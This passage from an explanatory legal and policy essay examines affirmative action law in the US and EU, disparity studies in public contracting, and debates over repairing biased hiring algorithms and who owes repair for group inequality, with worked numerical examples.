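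Preferences in training are easier to defend in both systems. In *Badeck*, the European court let German authorities reserve training places for women, because training gives people the qualifications that later employers demand. It also let them guarantee interviews to qualified women. *Weber* concerned training places too. A man or a white worker may still miss a training place he wanted, but afterwards everyone competes for the job itself on the same terms.

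### *Weber* and *Johnson* in 2026

*Weber* and *Johnson* remain binding precedents, but federal agencies no longer support employers who rely on them. On 29 June 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action* (Paretti and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the guidelines had allowed temporary, flexible plans that remedied discrimination or a manifest imbalance. An employer that followed them in good faith could use that as a defence if sued.

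Employers have lost this defence for anything they do after the vote, though not for earlier decisions. The loss may matter less than it seems. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the EEOC found no case in which a court had protected an employer because of the guidelines.

In its announcement, the EEOC (2026) argued that the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII, which gives every individual the same protection. It relied partly on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than others to prove discrimination. *Ames* did not involve an affirmative action plan, so it does not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*. The EEOC declined to say whether those decisions are still good law. As DirectEmployers notes, it deferred to the Justice Department, which had called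 the guidelines unconstitutional in an opinion earlier that month. Paretti and Goldstein point out that only the Supreme Court can settle the question.

The precedents are vulnerable because they fit the statute's text poorly. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted for the employer in *Johnson*, conceded that *Weber* and later cases permit what Title VII "read literally would prohibit". Their defenders can reply that Congress could have changed the statute if it disagreed. The majority in *Johnson* noted that nobody in Congress had proposed a bill to overturn *Weber*, and Congress left both decisions in place when it revised Title VII in 1991. Courts that care mainly about the text will give this argument little weight.

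An employer with a plan like Santa Clara County's could therefore still win in a lower court, but would face more risk than a year ago. FindLaw quotes former EEOC officials as saying that the rescission "will only expose employers to more legal risk". The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan of 4 June prioritizes cases about hiring quotas, requirements for diverse shortlists, and pay tied to demographic goals.

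### Whether repairing a hiring model is discrimination

A developer usually needs to know applicants' race or sex to find out whether a hiring model is biased and to repair it. Legal scholars disagree about whether using this information makes the repair discriminate against the applicants it doesn't help. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many repairs do not discriminate. Developers choose the data, the label and the inputs, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate but select different people. Since no single model is the correct one, an applicant whom the first version would have selected is not entitled to have the developer keep that version.

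On this view, a firm that replaces unrepresentative data or reconsiders what its model should predict removes an unfair obstacle, as the warehouse owner does by dropping the licence rule. Kim thinks that other repairs are probably unlawful, and that using race when the model makes its predictions is legally unclear.

Bent assumes that a model which uses race to counteract a disparity needs a justification, and argues that the law on affirmative action can supply one. A firm might rely on a manifest imbalance, as in *Johnson*, or on a strong basis in evidence, as in *Ricci*. Kim objects that this makes every race-aware repair unlawful until the developer meets a demanding standard, which may discourage developers from looking for bias. *Johnson* is also less secure now than when Bent wrote.

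Poe and El Mestari are more critical of these repairs. Writing about European law, they argue that forcing a model to select equal shares of each group is much like using a quota. They distinguish measuring a disparity, which changes no decision, from constraining the model until the disparity disappears. When groups differ in their qualifications, meeting the constraint requires undervaluing some people's qualifications and overvaluing others'. They do not object to outreach, to removing criteria that exclude more of one group, or to involving a wider range of people in a model's design. But they cite research on several commercial hiring systems whose data or training was altered to reduce disparities in selection, often measured by the four-fifths ratio.

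These positions differ on the licence example. Suppose the lorry firm trains a model on its decisions in Case 2, has 40 posts to fill, and hires only licence holders.

| | Hired from A | Hired from B | Chance for a licence holder in A | Chance for a licence holder in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies past decisions | 30 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| Model treats licence holders alike | 27 | 13 | about 44% | about 44% |
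| Model meets the four-fifths ratio | 22 | 18 | 37% | 60% |
| Model selects equal shares of all applicants | 20 | 20 | 33% | 67% |

If licence holders in both groups drive equally well, the firm could get the results in the second row by training the model on driving test results instead of its managers' choices. On Kim's view, this needs no special defence. Three people in A lose jobs, but the old model would have given them those jobs only because it had copied the managers' treatment of B. Poe and El Mestari's objection does not apply either, because the new label makes the model better at identifying good drivers and the firm imposes no target.

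If a court treated this modest repair as race-conscious, Bent's approach could make it harder to defend. The firm hired 25% of its drivers from a group with 33% of the licences, which is hardly a manifest imbalance. Chance could also explain the difference between the hiring rates, so the figures alone are not a strong basis in evidence. The example supports Kim's point that lawyers should first ask whether a repair disadvantages anybody because of race.

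Kim's argument is much weaker for the last row. A licence is a real requirement for driving a lorry, so the firm is not removing an arbitrary obstacle when it gives licence holders in B twice the chance of those in A. The firm would need the kind of defence Bent proposes, and *Johnson* would probably not provide one if the court compared the firm's workforce with licence holders. If a court also decided that a hiring model is an employment-related test, which Bent treats as an open question, separate cut-offs for the two groups would be unlawful whatever the justification. Poe and El Mestari's comparison with a quota fits this row well and the four-fifths row nearly as well.

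Poe and El Mestari's argument depends on the firm having measured qualifications correctly. They call it a fallacy to infer that groups are equal only from the view that they ought to be. But an employer may have evidence of equality, such as driving tests in which the groups do equally well. Bringing the model's selection rates closer together would then correct an error in the managers' decisions. Poe and El Mestari accept that such a constraint can improve accuracy when the data are unrepresentative, though they regard this as a coincidence. A better label is still the safer repair, because the firm can then see which individuals the managers underrated.

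*Ricci* complicates all three positions. If the firm has already told 30 people in A that they have won jobs, withdrawing the offers because too few members of B succeeded would resemble New Haven's decision. Retraining the model for the next round of applicants would not upset the same expectations, but the Justice Department might still object if the firm did it to change the racial balance.

The firm could narrow the licence gap itself by offering driving lessons to all its unlicensed applicants, 40 in A and 70 in B. If it had 30 places and drew lots, about 19 would go to B and 11 to A. If everyone passed, 49 people in B and 71 in A would hold licences, and a model that treated licence holders alike would select members of B at 69% of A's rate instead of 50%. The firm would have narrowed the gap without considering any applicant's group.

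## Public programmes based on group disparities

Any public body that finds a disparity can help everyone who needs it, as the lorry firm could with its driving lessons, but it needs more evidence to favour one group. In the United States, a city that prefers firms of a particular race has to identify discrimination, either its own or that of businesses in its area, and tailor the preference to that discrimination. Under European law, the group must be at a disadvantage, regardless of who caused it, and the measure must be proportionate.

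### Identified and societal discrimination

The American rule comes from two US Supreme Court cases. *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986) concerned teacher layoffs in Jackson, Michigan. After racial tension reached the town's schools, the school board agreed with the teachers' union that minority teachers would never make up a larger share of those laid off than of the whole staff. If they were 10% of the staff and the board cut 20 posts, at most two of them could lose their jobs, even if they were the newest teachers. The board later laid off nonminority teachers and kept minority teachers with less seniority.

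No court had found that the board discriminated in hiring. The lower courts allowed the agreement as a remedy for societal discrimination. They reasoned that minority pupils needed role models because minorities made up a smaller share of the teachers than of the pupils.

The Supreme Court ruled for the laid-off teachers by five votes to four. The leading opinion applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government that classifies people by race to have a compelling reason and to use means "narrowly tailored" to it. Four justices agreed that societal discrimination was "too amorphous" to justify a racial remedy that harmed innocent people. The relevant comparison for judging how a board hires is with qualified teachers in the local labour market. Comparing teachers with pupils gives no information about hiring, because pupils are not candidates for the posts. The role-model argument could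 also excuse discrimination, because a board with few Black pupils could use it to defend hiring few Black teachers.

The US Supreme Court's *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co* (1989) extended this reasoning to public contracts. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractor on each city construction project to subcontract at least 30% of the contract's value to firms owned and controlled by members of minority groups. Croson, the only bidder for one contract, lost it after the city refused to waive the 30% rule, and sued. The Court struck down the plan by six votes to three.

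Richmond's main evidence was that half of its residents were Black, while minority firms had received 0.67% of its main construction contracts. The Court held that this was the wrong comparison because most residents lack the qualifications for construction work. The city did not know how many minority firms were qualified, or how much they earned as subcontractors. It pointed out that local contractors' associations had almost no minority members, but it did not know how many minority firms were eligible to join. Officials had said that the industry discriminated, and Congress had made a similar finding about the whole country, but neither identified any particular instance of discrimination in Richmond.

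The plan was also poorly matched to the alleged discrimination. It covered Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Aleut owners, although the city had no evidence that its construction industry had discriminated against any of them. A prosperous minority-owned firm from anywhere in the country could benefit. The council had not considered measures open to owners of any race, such as financing small firms. Because the city had not identified a particular wrong, nobody could work out how large the preference should be or when it should end. Justice John Paul Stevens added that the plan was most likely to benefit firms that had survived discrimination and would do nothing for those it had destroyed.

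Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, relied on Richmond's history of school segregation and on reports to Congress, and described a tight-knit industry that had kept Black people from gaining experience. If he was right, counting only qualified firms misses part of the harm, just as holding experience constant misses the harm to women who lack experience because employers refused to hire them. The majority accepted that past discrimination had reduced opportunities for Black entrepreneurs, but said it was "sheer speculation" how many minority firms Richmond would otherwise have had. Even a large harm could therefore give a city no lawful basis for a racial preference, because nobody could measure it.

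The leading opinion in *Wygant* had required evidence that the public employer itself had discriminated. In *Croson*, the US Supreme Court accepted that a city could also respond to private discrimination in its area if it identified that discrimination "with some specificity". Ho and Xiang note in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that this covers a city that is only a "passive participant", for example because it pays contractors who refuse to deal with minority firms.

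### Disparity studies

In a part of *Croson* that four justices joined, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested a better comparison. If many qualified minority contractors are willing to do a job, and a city or its main contractors hire far fewer of them than their number would suggest, a court could infer that somebody is excluding them. According to Somin and Wilcox, in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*, that one sentence gave rise to a multimillion-dollar industry of consultants who write disparity studies for public bodies. The central measure in such a study is a ratio:

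Disparity ratio = group's share of contract spending ÷ group's share of available firms

A ratio of 1 means that the group's firms receive the share expected from their number. If Richmond's residents are used instead of its available firms, the ratio is 0.67 ÷ 50, or about 0.01. The ratio would have been 0.67 if minority firms had made up 1% of the qualified firms, and 1.34 if they had made up 0.5%, in which case they would have received more than their expected share.

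Suppose a city awards 50 road contracts worth $2 million each. Firms whose owners belong to group B win three of them, or 6% of the money. To bid, a firm needs a bond, an insurer's guarantee to pay the city if the firm fails to finish the work.

| Who counts as available | Total | In group B | B's share | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 500,000 | 150,000 | 30% | 0.20 |
| All construction firms in the area | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0.40 |
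| Firms that can build roads and want city work | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Firms in the row above that can also get a bond | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1.20 |

The contracts are the same in every row, but the last row suggests that B's firms are slightly over-represented, while the other rows suggest that they are badly under-represented. The first two rows include people who cannot build roads or do not want to, so their ratios partly reflect differences in skills and interests. The last row counts only bonded firms, so if insurers refuse bonds to sound firms because their owners belong to B, its ratio leaves out that discrimination. If insurers judge firms by their finances alone, the last row's ratio of 1.20 is the better guide to whether the city treats eligible bidders alike.

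Federal rules now push studies towards the narrower counts. The US Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025), a rule discussed below, requires a detailed analysis of firms' capacity in any disparity study that states and cities use to set goals for federally funded contracts. This keeps a study from counting a two-person firm as available to build a motorway. But firms grow by winning contracts, so firms owned by members of a group that cities shut out in the past will have less capacity today.

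The shortfall could also be due to chance. If the third row is the right one, B's firms would be expected to win about five of the 50 contracts, and they would win three or fewer by chance about one time in four. If the city had awarded 500 contracts and B's firms had won 30, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the shortfall would be about three standard deviations and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

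Somin and Wilcox doubt that even a large disparity supports an inference of discrimination, because groups enter different trades for reasons other than discrimination. They mention Cambodian Americans, who run many doughnut shops largely because one early baker succeeded. This objection is strong against the first two rows of the table but weaker against the third, which leaves out everyone who chose another trade. Firms in that row may still differ in size, price and experience.

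A sound study can show that a group's firms receive less public work than comparable firms, but not, by itself, who is responsible. The city chooses the main contractors, the main contractors choose the subcontractors, and banks and insurers influence who can bid. If B's firms won 10% of the main contracts and 2% of the subcontracts, the city's own choices would look fair, but its contractors' choices would need explaining. The city could ask those contractors for the quotations they rejected to see whether they passed over cheaper offers from B's firms. Ho and Xiang report that, for this reason, public bodies often combine the ratio with regressions and testimony about particular incidents.

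If a city finds incidents of discrimination by its contractors, it may not need a preference, because it can enforce a ban on discrimination instead. Richmond had had such a ban since 1975, but the US Supreme Court noted that the city could not point to a single violation. Enforcing a ban penalises the firms that broke it, whereas a set-aside also takes work from firms that never discriminated.

### After the Harvard ruling

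In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had defended it by citing the benefits of diversity, such as training future leaders. According to Somin and Wilcox of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against racial preferences, the Court called these goals "commendable" but too vague for a judge to tell whether the universities had achieved them. The Court still recognised only two reasons for using race, which were preventing prison riots and remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that broke the law.

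Somin and Wilcox conclude that disparity studies are no longer enough, because a ratio is not itself an instance of discrimination. On a more cautious reading, the decision relied on *Croson* and left it in place, so a large gap among qualified firms could still be evidence of unlawful discrimination. But O'Connor's sentence about such gaps in *Croson* never had the support of five justices, which weakens this reading.

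A federal judge in Texas took the stricter view on 28 July 2026. Houston had run a contracting programme for minority and women-owned firms since 1984, and the white owners of two landscaping businesses sued over it, KWBU (2026) reports. The programme set goals for minority participation. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Court Strikes Down Houston’s Race-Based Public Contracting Program* explains that it could require other contractors to pass a share of their work to certified minority firms, which did not face the same requirement. A contractor that missed a goal could show that it had tried to meet it, but Somin and Wilcox count 16 steps it had to take to prove this.

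The judge held that Houston had not pointed to particular cases in which past discrimination broke the law, according to JURIST's *US federal judge strikes down Houston’s race-based contracting program* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the judge also rejected the city's argument that the Harvard ruling applied only to universities, partly because the Supreme Court had recently applied it to electoral districts. The injunction covers only the racial parts of the programme. The next day the city attorney was considering an appeal, according to ABC13 Houston's *Federal judge says Houston can't consider race when awarding contracts* (2026). A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but this one shows cities with similar programmes how a judge may apply the Harvard ruling to them.

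The federal government has also changed its programmes. According to ACRA's *DOT Issues Interim Final Rule on DBE ACDBE Programs*, Congress has aimed since 1983 to direct at least 10% of federal transport funding to disadvantaged firms. The law presumed that women and members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, while everyone else had to prove it. In September 2024, a court in Kentucky found that this presumption was probably unconstitutional, because the government had no evidence that the transport department had discriminated against each of the groups covered.

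The US Department of Transportation dropped the presumption on 3 October 2025. Every owner now has to show disadvantage individually, firms already in the programme must qualify again, and states and cities may not set goals for particular contracts until that review is complete. The department also ended a requirement to record the race and sex of the owners of all firms that bid. States and cities will therefore find it harder to calculate a disparity ratio among actual bidders, even if only to check for discrimination.

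In 2026 the Small Business Administration also changed the eligibility rules for its 8(a) programme, which helps disadvantaged firms compete for federal contracts. According to the National Law Review, the agency had presumed since 1986 that Black, Hispanic, Native American and some Asian American owners were socially disadvantaged. A court in Tennessee ruled against that presumption in 2023. Redstone GCI's *Small Business Administration (SBA) Issues Final Rule on 8(a) Program* explains that, under a rule in force since 10 September 2026, US citizens of any race can qualify if they show that discrimination or bias caused them material harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SBA Finalizes Rule Broadly Changing Social Disadvantage Requirements in 8(a) Program* (2026) notes that firms belonging to tribes and similar organisations are exempt, and that individual owners already in the programme need not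 prove disadvantage again.

Both programmes still help people whom the government did not wrong. An owner who lost business because a private bank discriminated can qualify for 8(a). But the government now requires evidence about the individual owner, and a disparity between groups no longer qualifies anyone. This requirement addresses Stevens's complaint that preferences reach prosperous firms that never suffered discrimination. It also excludes people who cannot document the discrimination they suffered, such as a builder who never learned why an insurer refused a bond.

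States are divided over these programmes. Texas officials removed the race and sex criteria from the state's contracting programme, but the old version is back for now after a legal challenge, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Historically Underutilized Business Program Temporarily Restored*.

### Scaling a correction to the body's own responsibility

Three years before the Harvard ruling, Ho and Xiang proposed using the contracting cases as the legal basis for correcting algorithms. They expected courts to treat most methods that adjust scores or thresholds by race as affirmative action, and the law on university admissions would then have ruled those methods out. The Supreme Court had already struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, because it used race mechanically, as any computer adjustment for race would.

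In the contracting cases, courts allowed numerical adjustments, such as treating minority firms' bids as if they were a few per cent lower. But they required strong evidence that the public body had played a part in the disparity, and a remedy that matched it. Ho and Xiang argue that an agency should likewise correct an algorithm by the amount of disparity that the agency's own past discrimination caused. Developers would then know how large a correction should be, which fairness criteria do not specify.

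Suppose a city uses software to score bidders on quality, and B's firms score 12 points lower on average. An investigation finds that the city's inspectors marked B's firms down by 4 points for work of the same standard as other firms'. The other 8 points reflect smaller crews and less equipment. On this proposal, the city could justify a correction of 4 points, but not 12. It would have to deal with the remaining 8 in another way, such as by helping small firms buy equipment.

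Ho and Xiang use risk scores as an example. Wisconsin's highest court allowed separate scoring models for men and women, because women reoffend less often and a single model would exaggerate their risk. But if the recorded difference is partly because courts have been more lenient towards women, a separate model for women would build that leniency into the scores. The state would need to estimate the leniency to know whether to use two models and how much their scores should differ.

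The proposal's main limitation is that it leaves much inequality uncorrected. An agency that trains a hiring algorithm on a technology company's records may copy that company's discrimination without being responsible for it. An agency that has recently reorganised may have no past conduct to correct. Ho and Xiang accept that many biases would go without a remedy. They suggest, however, that research on how government caused disparities, for example by helping to segregate housing, could widen the responsibility of public bodies. They also defend the proposal's narrow scope, arguing that a correction limited to the body's own contribution is less likely to go too far and disadvantage other people.

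They warned that the courts might turn against racial classifications in contracting as well, and the Houston decision is a step in that direction. An estimate that inspectors took off 4 points on average might not count as a specific instance of unlawful discrimination, although proof that particular inspectors marked firms down because of race would come closer. A city with such proof could also have new inspectors reassess the same work, just as an employer can have biased appraisals redone. The proposal is therefore most useful where nobody can repeat the original judgement, because the road has been resurfaced or the records are gone.

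### Race-neutral programmes and proxies

In *Croson*, O'Connor wrote that a city could, without any evidence of discrimination, simplify bidding, relax its bonding rules, and offer training and finance to disadvantaged entrepreneurs of all races. In the example of the 50 road contracts, 200 of the 400 qualified firms could not get a bond, and members of B owned 30 of those 200. If the city guaranteed bonds for all 200, B's share of the firms able to bid would rise from 5% to 10%. If each group then won contracts in proportion to its share of those firms, B's firms would win five contracts instead of three.

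Such a programme is an expensive way to help B alone, because 170 of the 200 firms it assists belong to people outside B. That is a drawback if the city cares only about the disparity, but an advantage if it thinks every sound firm without a bond deserves help.

Somin and Wilcox support such programmes. They praise San Diego for offering small local firms bid discounts, mentoring and help with bonds. But they argue that some apparently neutral programmes are proxy discrimination, in which officials choose a criterion such as a postcode because it will produce the racial result they want. Under *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about housing, courts look for such a purpose in a policy's effects, its history, the events leading up to it, and what officials said at the time. Somin and Wilcox think that giving contracts to firms from certain districts could fail this test. They are less worried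 about wealth limits, because existing ones are too high to track race closely. The 8(a) programme, for example, accepted owners worth up to $850,000, while the median white American's net worth was $285,000.

So far, appeal courts have been reluctant to find proxy discrimination. A school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, abolished the entrance exam for a selective high school and gave most places to the top pupils at each middle school. The change reduced the number of Asian American pupils admitted, but an appeal court upheld it, partly because Asian Americans were still over-represented in the entering class. In Boston, three selective schools began allocating most places by postcode. Another appeal court upheld that plan, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Somin and Wilcox think the Fairfax decision was wrong, but point out that both courts used the *Arlington Heights*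 test. Under that test, a court could still strike down a plan with clearer evidence of a racial purpose.

*Croson* offers a stronger reply, because the US Supreme Court faulted Richmond for not considering "race-neutral means to increase minority business participation". It could hardly have done so if wanting to increase minority participation made any measure unlawful. Even Justice Antonin Scalia, who would have allowed fewer racial remedies than the other justices in the majority, wrote that a state could give preference to small or new businesses, or to identified victims of discrimination of any race. Opponents of proxies can accept this and still object to a city that tests several criteria and adopts whichever produces a chosen racial balance. Bond guarantees are easy to defend against that objection, since they help any firm that has trouble getting bonds. A discount for firms from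 one postcode is harder to defend, because it takes contracts from equally small firms in the next.

### Positive action in the European Union

European law allows a public body to take positive action without tracing a disadvantage to discrimination by anyone in particular. The racial equality directive allows this in its article on positive action, and the EU's founding treaty likewise allows "specific advantages" that make it easier for the under-represented sex to pursue a career. Neither provision requires governments to take positive action.

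In *Lommers* (2002), the European Court of Justice considered a Dutch ministry that reserved its subsidised nursery places for the children of its female staff and admitted men's children only in emergencies. Women were badly under-represented at the ministry, and a shortage of affordable childcare made mothers more likely than fathers to give up their jobs. The court did not require proof that the ministry had caused the shortage. It accepted the scheme because the places were few and men could still look for childcare elsewhere, on condition that fathers bringing up children alone had access on the same terms as mothers.

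That condition is an example of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and to go no further than necessary. The court's limits on hiring preferences for women rest on the same principle. American courts and the European court both ask whether a measure fits its purpose. But a European government may aim to reduce a group's disadvantage, while an American government that uses race must aim to remedy identified discrimination.

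A 2014 European directive on public contracts offers a contrast with Richmond. It lets public bodies reserve contracts for organisations whose main aim is to integrate disabled or disadvantaged people into work, if such people make up at least 30% of their staff. The directive's preamble includes members of disadvantaged minorities in this group. An enterprise that trains unemployed Roma builders might therefore qualify without proof that the city had ever discriminated against Roma. Eligibility depends on the organisation's staff and main aim, so a prosperous firm would not qualify merely because its owner was Roma.

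### What each kind of programme needs, and what it achieves

The table lists the finding a public body needs for each kind of programme when the group is racial or ethnic. American courts apply a somewhat less demanding test to preferences based on sex.

| Programme | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach open to all | Advertising contracts more widely | No finding of discrimination | No finding of discrimination |
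| Training or finance open to all | Guaranteeing bonds for small firms | No finding of discrimination | No finding of discrimination |
| Place-based aid | Grants to firms in a poor district | Evidence of local need, and no purpose of discriminating by race | Evidence of local need, and a sufficient justification if the rule disadvantages an ethnic group |
| Training reserved for a group | A building course for members of B | Identified discrimination, and a close fit | A disadvantage linked to ethnic origin, and proportionality |
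| Preference in awarding jobs or contracts | A bid discount for B's firms | Identified discrimination, and a close fit | A disadvantage, proportionality and, for jobs, individual assessment |
| Fixed quota | 30% of every contract for B's firms | Almost never lawful, even with such a finding | Very hard to justify for jobs, easier for training places |

A disparity alone is therefore enough to prompt either of the first two kinds of programme, and a public body needs more evidence when a programme takes more from people outside the group. A lawful programme can still fail, so the body also needs to know what such programmes have achieved.

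Set-asides raised the number of Black business owners. Chatterji, Chay and Fairlie (2014), in *The Impact of City Contracting Set-Asides on Black Self-Employment and Employment*, compared American cities that introduced these programmes in different years of the 1980s to estimate their effect. After a city introduced one, the gap in self-employment between Black and white men narrowed by about three percentage points. The gains came mainly in industries that relied on city contracts, which makes it more likely that the programmes caused them. But they went mostly to better-educated men, which fits Stevens's prediction. The evidence that Black employment also rose was weaker.

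Preferences can also raise what the public pays. California banned them in state contracts after a 1996 referendum, but they continued in road projects with federal funding. Marion (2009), in *How Costly Is Affirmative Action?*, found that the price of state-funded projects fell by 5.6% relative to federally funded ones after the ban. To judge whether the preferences were worth this cost, a state would also have to value the business they brought to minority firms and the experience those firms gained.

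The best evidence for a race-neutral alternative comes from university admissions. Texas guarantees places at its public universities to pupils near the top of every high school in the state. Because many schools are largely Black or Hispanic, the rule admits more pupils from those groups than test scores alone would. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023) found in *Winners and Losers?* that pupils from schools that had previously sent few people to the leading campus became more likely to graduate and later earned more. Pupils from other schools whom the rule pushed out of that campus did not do measurably worse, since most went to other good universities. A building firm that loses a public contract may not find comparable work elsewhere, so the result may not apply to public contracts.

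Evidence on help for small firms is weaker. Somin and Wilcox report that Los Angeles County has helped 2,150 small businesses win 134,772 county contracts through workshops and advice. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those contracts the businesses would have won anyway. A county with more applicants than places could find out by assigning places by lottery and comparing how many contracts were later won by the firms that got a place and the firms that didn't.

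## Who owes repair and who may bear its cost

In Case 1, the lorry firm hires half the licence holders in each group, yet members of B get only 15 of its 45 jobs. Suppose B has fewer licence holders because driving schools turned most people in B away for years. An audit of the firm would find nothing to correct, but the inequality would still be unjust. Some people think only the driving schools owe B anything. Others would share the duty among everyone who sustains or benefits from the injustice, or give it mainly to the state. Still others care less about who caused the gap than about how each response would affect people's lives.

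### Wrongdoers alone

The narrowest view has three premises: repair means undoing a wrong, only those who did the wrong have a duty to undo it, and a firm that treats equally qualified applicants alike does not wrong them. These premises imply that the driving schools, not the firm, owe repair to B.

Even if only the party that discriminated owes repair, the duty can extend to old wrongs, because institutions outlive the people who run them. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Federal Housing Administration once refused to insure mortgages in the neighbourhoods where most Black people lived. The officials responsible have gone, but the government they worked for can still owe repair. It is less clear how long such a duty lasts. Ho and Xiang, who would have public bodies correct only the bias they caused, ask whether something like a statute of limitations should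 apply to old discrimination.

The premise about the firm holds only if the job requires a licence, as lorry driving does and warehouse work does not.

Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that the firm owes no repair. It could still have a duty to help, just as someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond has a duty to help without having pushed the child in. The conclusion that a disparity alone never gives the firm a duty requires a further premise, that every duty to reduce inequality is a duty of repair. The narrow view can also leave victims with nobody to turn to, since it implies that nobody owes B anything if the driving schools have closed.

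### Everyone who sustains or benefits from the injustice

Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, in which harm results from many people following accepted rules, suggests spreading responsibility more widely. On this account, many ordinary decisions keep an unjust arrangement in place, and those who make or benefit from them share responsibility for changing it. The firm turns a gap in licences into a gap in jobs and pay, so it shares that responsibility even if it deserves no blame.

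Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, would similarly judge an algorithm by whether its use worsens or eases existing racial stratification. One of their examples is an insurer that tracks how its customers drive. People with low-paid jobs and irregular shifts may often drive through areas the insurer classes as statistically unsafe, so it charges them more. This satisfies the industry's standard of "actuarial fairness", under which premiums should match expected losses whatever the cause. But Black Americans are poorer on average, so they bear more of the extra cost.

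Those who help to sustain an injustice are not always those who benefit from it. The lorry firm helps to sustain the gap in jobs, but it would probably gain from having more licensed drivers. Licence holders in A do nothing to sustain the gap, yet they benefit from it. If B also had 60 licence holders, 120 people would compete for the 45 jobs, and each person's chance of getting one would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

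People disagree about whether an innocent person who benefits from a wrong owes anything. If Bill stole Alice's computer and gave it to Charles, Charles would have to give it back, because it still belongs to Alice. But no member of B ever owned one of the firm's jobs, so the licence holders in A have nothing of B's to return. The case against the firm is stronger, because it can change what it does. But that doesn't settle how much it should do. Thousands of employers hire licensed drivers, and it seems reasonable to expect more from a large company or a trade association than from a haulier with three lorries.

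### The state

Under another argument, most of the duty falls on the state rather than on employers. How opportunities are shared concerns the whole society, so everyone should help pay to improve it, according to their means. Only the state can tax people on that basis and provide schooling and training to all who need them. The firm should therefore obey the law and pay its taxes, and the state should deal with the gap in licences.

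This view has the advantage that the cost doesn't depend on which firms happen to be hiring. The state can also act without knowing who caused the gap. But the argument gives B no special claim. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that most theories of distributive justice are about individuals. An unlicensed person in A who could never afford lessons has the same claim as someone in B in the same position.

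Hertweck and colleagues think group figures still matter because no real system gives everyone what a theory of justice says they should have. The figures can show whether the failures fall mainly on one group. Suppose the state wants to offer lessons to all 110 unlicensed applicants but reaches only 80 of them, 36 of the 40 in A and 44 of the 70 in B. It has failed 10% of those in A and 37% of those in B. Even a state that cared only about individuals would have a reason to investigate the difference.

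The argument is weakest when the state does nothing. The firm can object to doing the state's share as well as its own, and people in B can reply that they should not have to wait for lessons until a government acts.

### Effects on welfare

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, begins with two invented cases. In one, a company uses a program to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. The program passes over Lakisha because it predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because it predicts that he will have to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination because the program maximises profits as intended. In the other, a university accepts lower predicted grades from applicants in under-represented groups, and an auditor calls its program biased.

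Kasy objects to both verdicts because they rest on what Kasy calls the fairness paradigm, under which unequal treatment is acceptable if it serves the decision-maker's goal and wrong otherwise. Kasy prefers a welfare paradigm, under which decisions are judged by their consequences for the people they affect, usually with more weight given to those who are worse off. Social welfare is then the average of v(Y), where Y is how well each person is doing and v rises more slowly as Y increases.

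For example, let Y be weekly income and v its square root. A job would raise one applicant's income from £400 to £900 and another's from £100 to £600. Both would gain £500, but the first applicant's v would rise by 10, from 20 to 30, and the second's by 14.5, from 10 to 24.5. The welfare paradigm therefore favours the poorer applicant, regardless of their group or why they are poor.

Kasy also argues that most fairness criteria encode the interests of employers and lenders, and supports this with a proof that a decision-maker whose profits are close to the maximum comes close to satisfying them. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the gap in false positive rates between two groups can be no larger than:

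e/a + e/b

Here e is the share of all decisions that are wrong, and a and b are the shares of all applicants who belong to the first and second group, respectively, and lack the property that the program predicts. When e is close to zero, the gap must also be small.

Few programs are accurate enough for this limit to matter. The lending program described earlier, which had a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, made 36 mistakes in 200 decisions, so e is 18%. Of all applicants, 20% were people in A who would not repay, and 35% were people in B who would not repay. The limit is then 141 percentage points, which rules nothing out, and the actual gap was 21 points. With two mistakes in 200 decisions, the limit would be about 8 points. Kasy's result shows that a nearly perfect program can satisfy most criteria and still leave a large inequality in place, but not that the criteria are useless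 to the people an ordinary, error-prone program turns down.

One difficulty with the welfare paradigm is that someone has to decide whose welfare counts. If the poorer applicant is a worse driver, for example, hiring them may harm other road users. Kasy raises this question without settling it, and allows for a mixed standard that gives some weight to the employer's profits. Another difficulty is that the firm may have no duty to bring about the outcome that is best for society. Causes still matter in practice in Kasy's account, because a government that wants to reduce inequality has to know what produces it.

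### From a gap to a duty

Computer scientists often skip these arguments. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) compares their usual method to what political philosophers call ideal theory. A researcher imagines a fair world, picks a statistic that would be equal across groups there, and adjusts the program until the statistic is equal in the real world. Fazelpour and Lipton object that the size of the gap between groups doesn't show whose discrimination it reflects, or when the person now making the decision has a duty, or even a right, to intervene.

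They give the example of American universities, where Asian and Black students are both represented at different rates from white students, which violates demographic parity. But Asian students are overrepresented despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. A rule that forced all three groups to the same rate would treat the two differences as the same problem.

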